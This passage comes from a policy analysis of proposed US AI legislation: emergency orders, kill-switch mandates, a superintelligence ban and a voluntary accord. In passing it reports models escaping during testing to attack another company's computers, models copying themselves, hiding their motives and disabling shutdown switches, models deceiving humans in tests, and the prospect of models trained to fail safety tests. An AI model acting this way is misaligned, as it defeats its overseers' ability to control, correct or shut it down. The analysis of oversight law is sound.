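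The bill tries to stop officials from using other laws to avoid these limits. It would bar anyone in the federal government, including the President, from restricting a frontier model in any other way on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still give the reason cited in the June letter, the danger that foreign military intelligence services would get Anthropic's models, without mentioning catastrophe.

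### Released copies and the 72-hour deadline

An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped it do what the order forbade. It would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading the order by making a small change and releasing the model under a new name.

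The bills would not reach someone who had already downloaded a model's weights and was running them independently. For open models, the power to halt a system is useful only before release, when there may be the least evidence of danger.

The 72-hour deadline is short enough for some dangers but much too long for others. A terrorist would probably need weeks or months to make a virus, but OpenAI's August report dated the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, so it might have been over before a referral was due. The 72 hours also start only when the verifier reaches a conclusion, which could take weeks of testing. The Secretary can act without a referral, but must first learn of the problem, and a developer would have 72 hours to report most incidents. When agents are already attacking other computers, the developer's staff will almost always be the only people able to stop them in time.

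### Preemption and Trahan's revisions

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* cites the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as examples of the kind of law the ban is meant to displace. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The ban has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

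The ban on state rules would apply once the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish federal safety plans and hire auditors. So for part of that year, a developer might have no state or federal duty to publish a plan.

A single national standard would spare developers from writing similar reports to different deadlines. But Illinois, California and New York acted while Congress did not, and permanent preemption would stop them from responding to dangers Congress missed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. She would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

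### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the other July bill, H.R. 9917. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the government order them to do so.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
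| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What must come first | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or causing 10 deaths |
| How long the order lasts | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | No set limit |
| When the company can go to court | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Within 60 days of the order |
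| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The two powers would work best together. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official could act if a model hid its actions from its monitors, without having to predict a catastrophe. But the official could not act on a test showing that a model could help make a virus. If someone then used the model to make one, the official might be able to act only after people had died.

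The Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack that helped to prompt it. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. The government could argue that the test ended once the models reached another company's computers, since the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. The Act also applies only to systems that a company offers to outside customers and that bring in at least $500 million a year. The Secretary would therefore have no power under the Act if a developer lost control of an unreleased model.

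The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* quotes a supporter who said that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Another supporter argued that companies with reliable controls would be able to sell AI for higher-stakes work. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security officials would give the shutdown order and the company would carry it out, so the department would not have a switch of its own.

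Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the practical objection that advanced models can resist being switched off. Models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. A shutdown system that works on a company's own servers won't stop a copy running elsewhere. These risks are a reason to build and test the controls early, but the bill's requirement would falsely reassure people if officials only checked that a switch existed.

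TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the bill raises concerns about business continuity for companies that depend on frontier AI models. If a hospital used one to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could put patients at risk. The bill partly addresses this by directing officials to consider slower service, limits on particular abilities, or a switch to an older model.

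### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill on 3 September and presented it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

After the pause, a developer would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These rules are much closer to the licences that Altman and others proposed in 2023 than anything in the House bills from July. They would also address the danger that a system is stolen or escapes control before release, because officials would be involved from the planning stage.

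*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

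That comparison shows the bill's main legal weakness, which is that a court might find its definitions too vague for a criminal law. A prosecutor can tell a jury what a nuclear weapon is, but experts disagree about whether today's best models already match people across a broad range of tasks. Casar also highlighted a ban on "precursor" abilities, which include deceiving humans, something some existing models have done in tests. A law that specified the tests a model must not pass would be easier to defend, although developers might then train models to fail them.

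Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom thinks the most likely outcome of current development is an existential catastrophe.

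Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on one. If Chinese developers kept going, they could catch up during the pause, and companies outside US law might end up building the same dangerous systems. But if US companies are well ahead, a short pause would take away less of their lead and could prevent the accidents most likely to happen first. Steinhauser praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

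### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary, leaves room for later regulation, and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

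The accord's advantage is that companies could begin hiring auditors at once, while verifiers under the FRONTIER Act might not start for more than a year. But a company could ignore an audit without facing a fine. Casar said that no other industry lets companies set commitments according to their own tolerance for risk. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

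The FTC might be able to enforce the accord in part. If a company publicly promised to use an outside auditor and then secretly did not, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive, but it could do nothing about a company that openly withdrew.

### The next Congress

None of these bills had become law by 4 December, and any still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. The Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas a final law should include or whether it should displace state laws.

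Democrats won both houses in November, with majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will run the committees, call hearings and choose which bills reach a vote. Moran also co-leads a new bipartisan House group on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. The Sanders–Casar bill still looks unlikely to pass because it goes far beyond what most Democrats have supported.

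Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. To reach those totals, Democrats would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry, and he would have a particular reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act, because it would limit his power to act against AI developers under other laws. Overriding state laws, which he has sought to do since 2025, may be the strongest inducement Congress could offer him, but Trahan's revision would remove much of it.

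Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March proposals, which covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. None of those subjects requires a power to stop a model, so Democrats would have to add that power to a bill Trump wanted for other reasons. They could also attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto, although Trump vetoed it in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.
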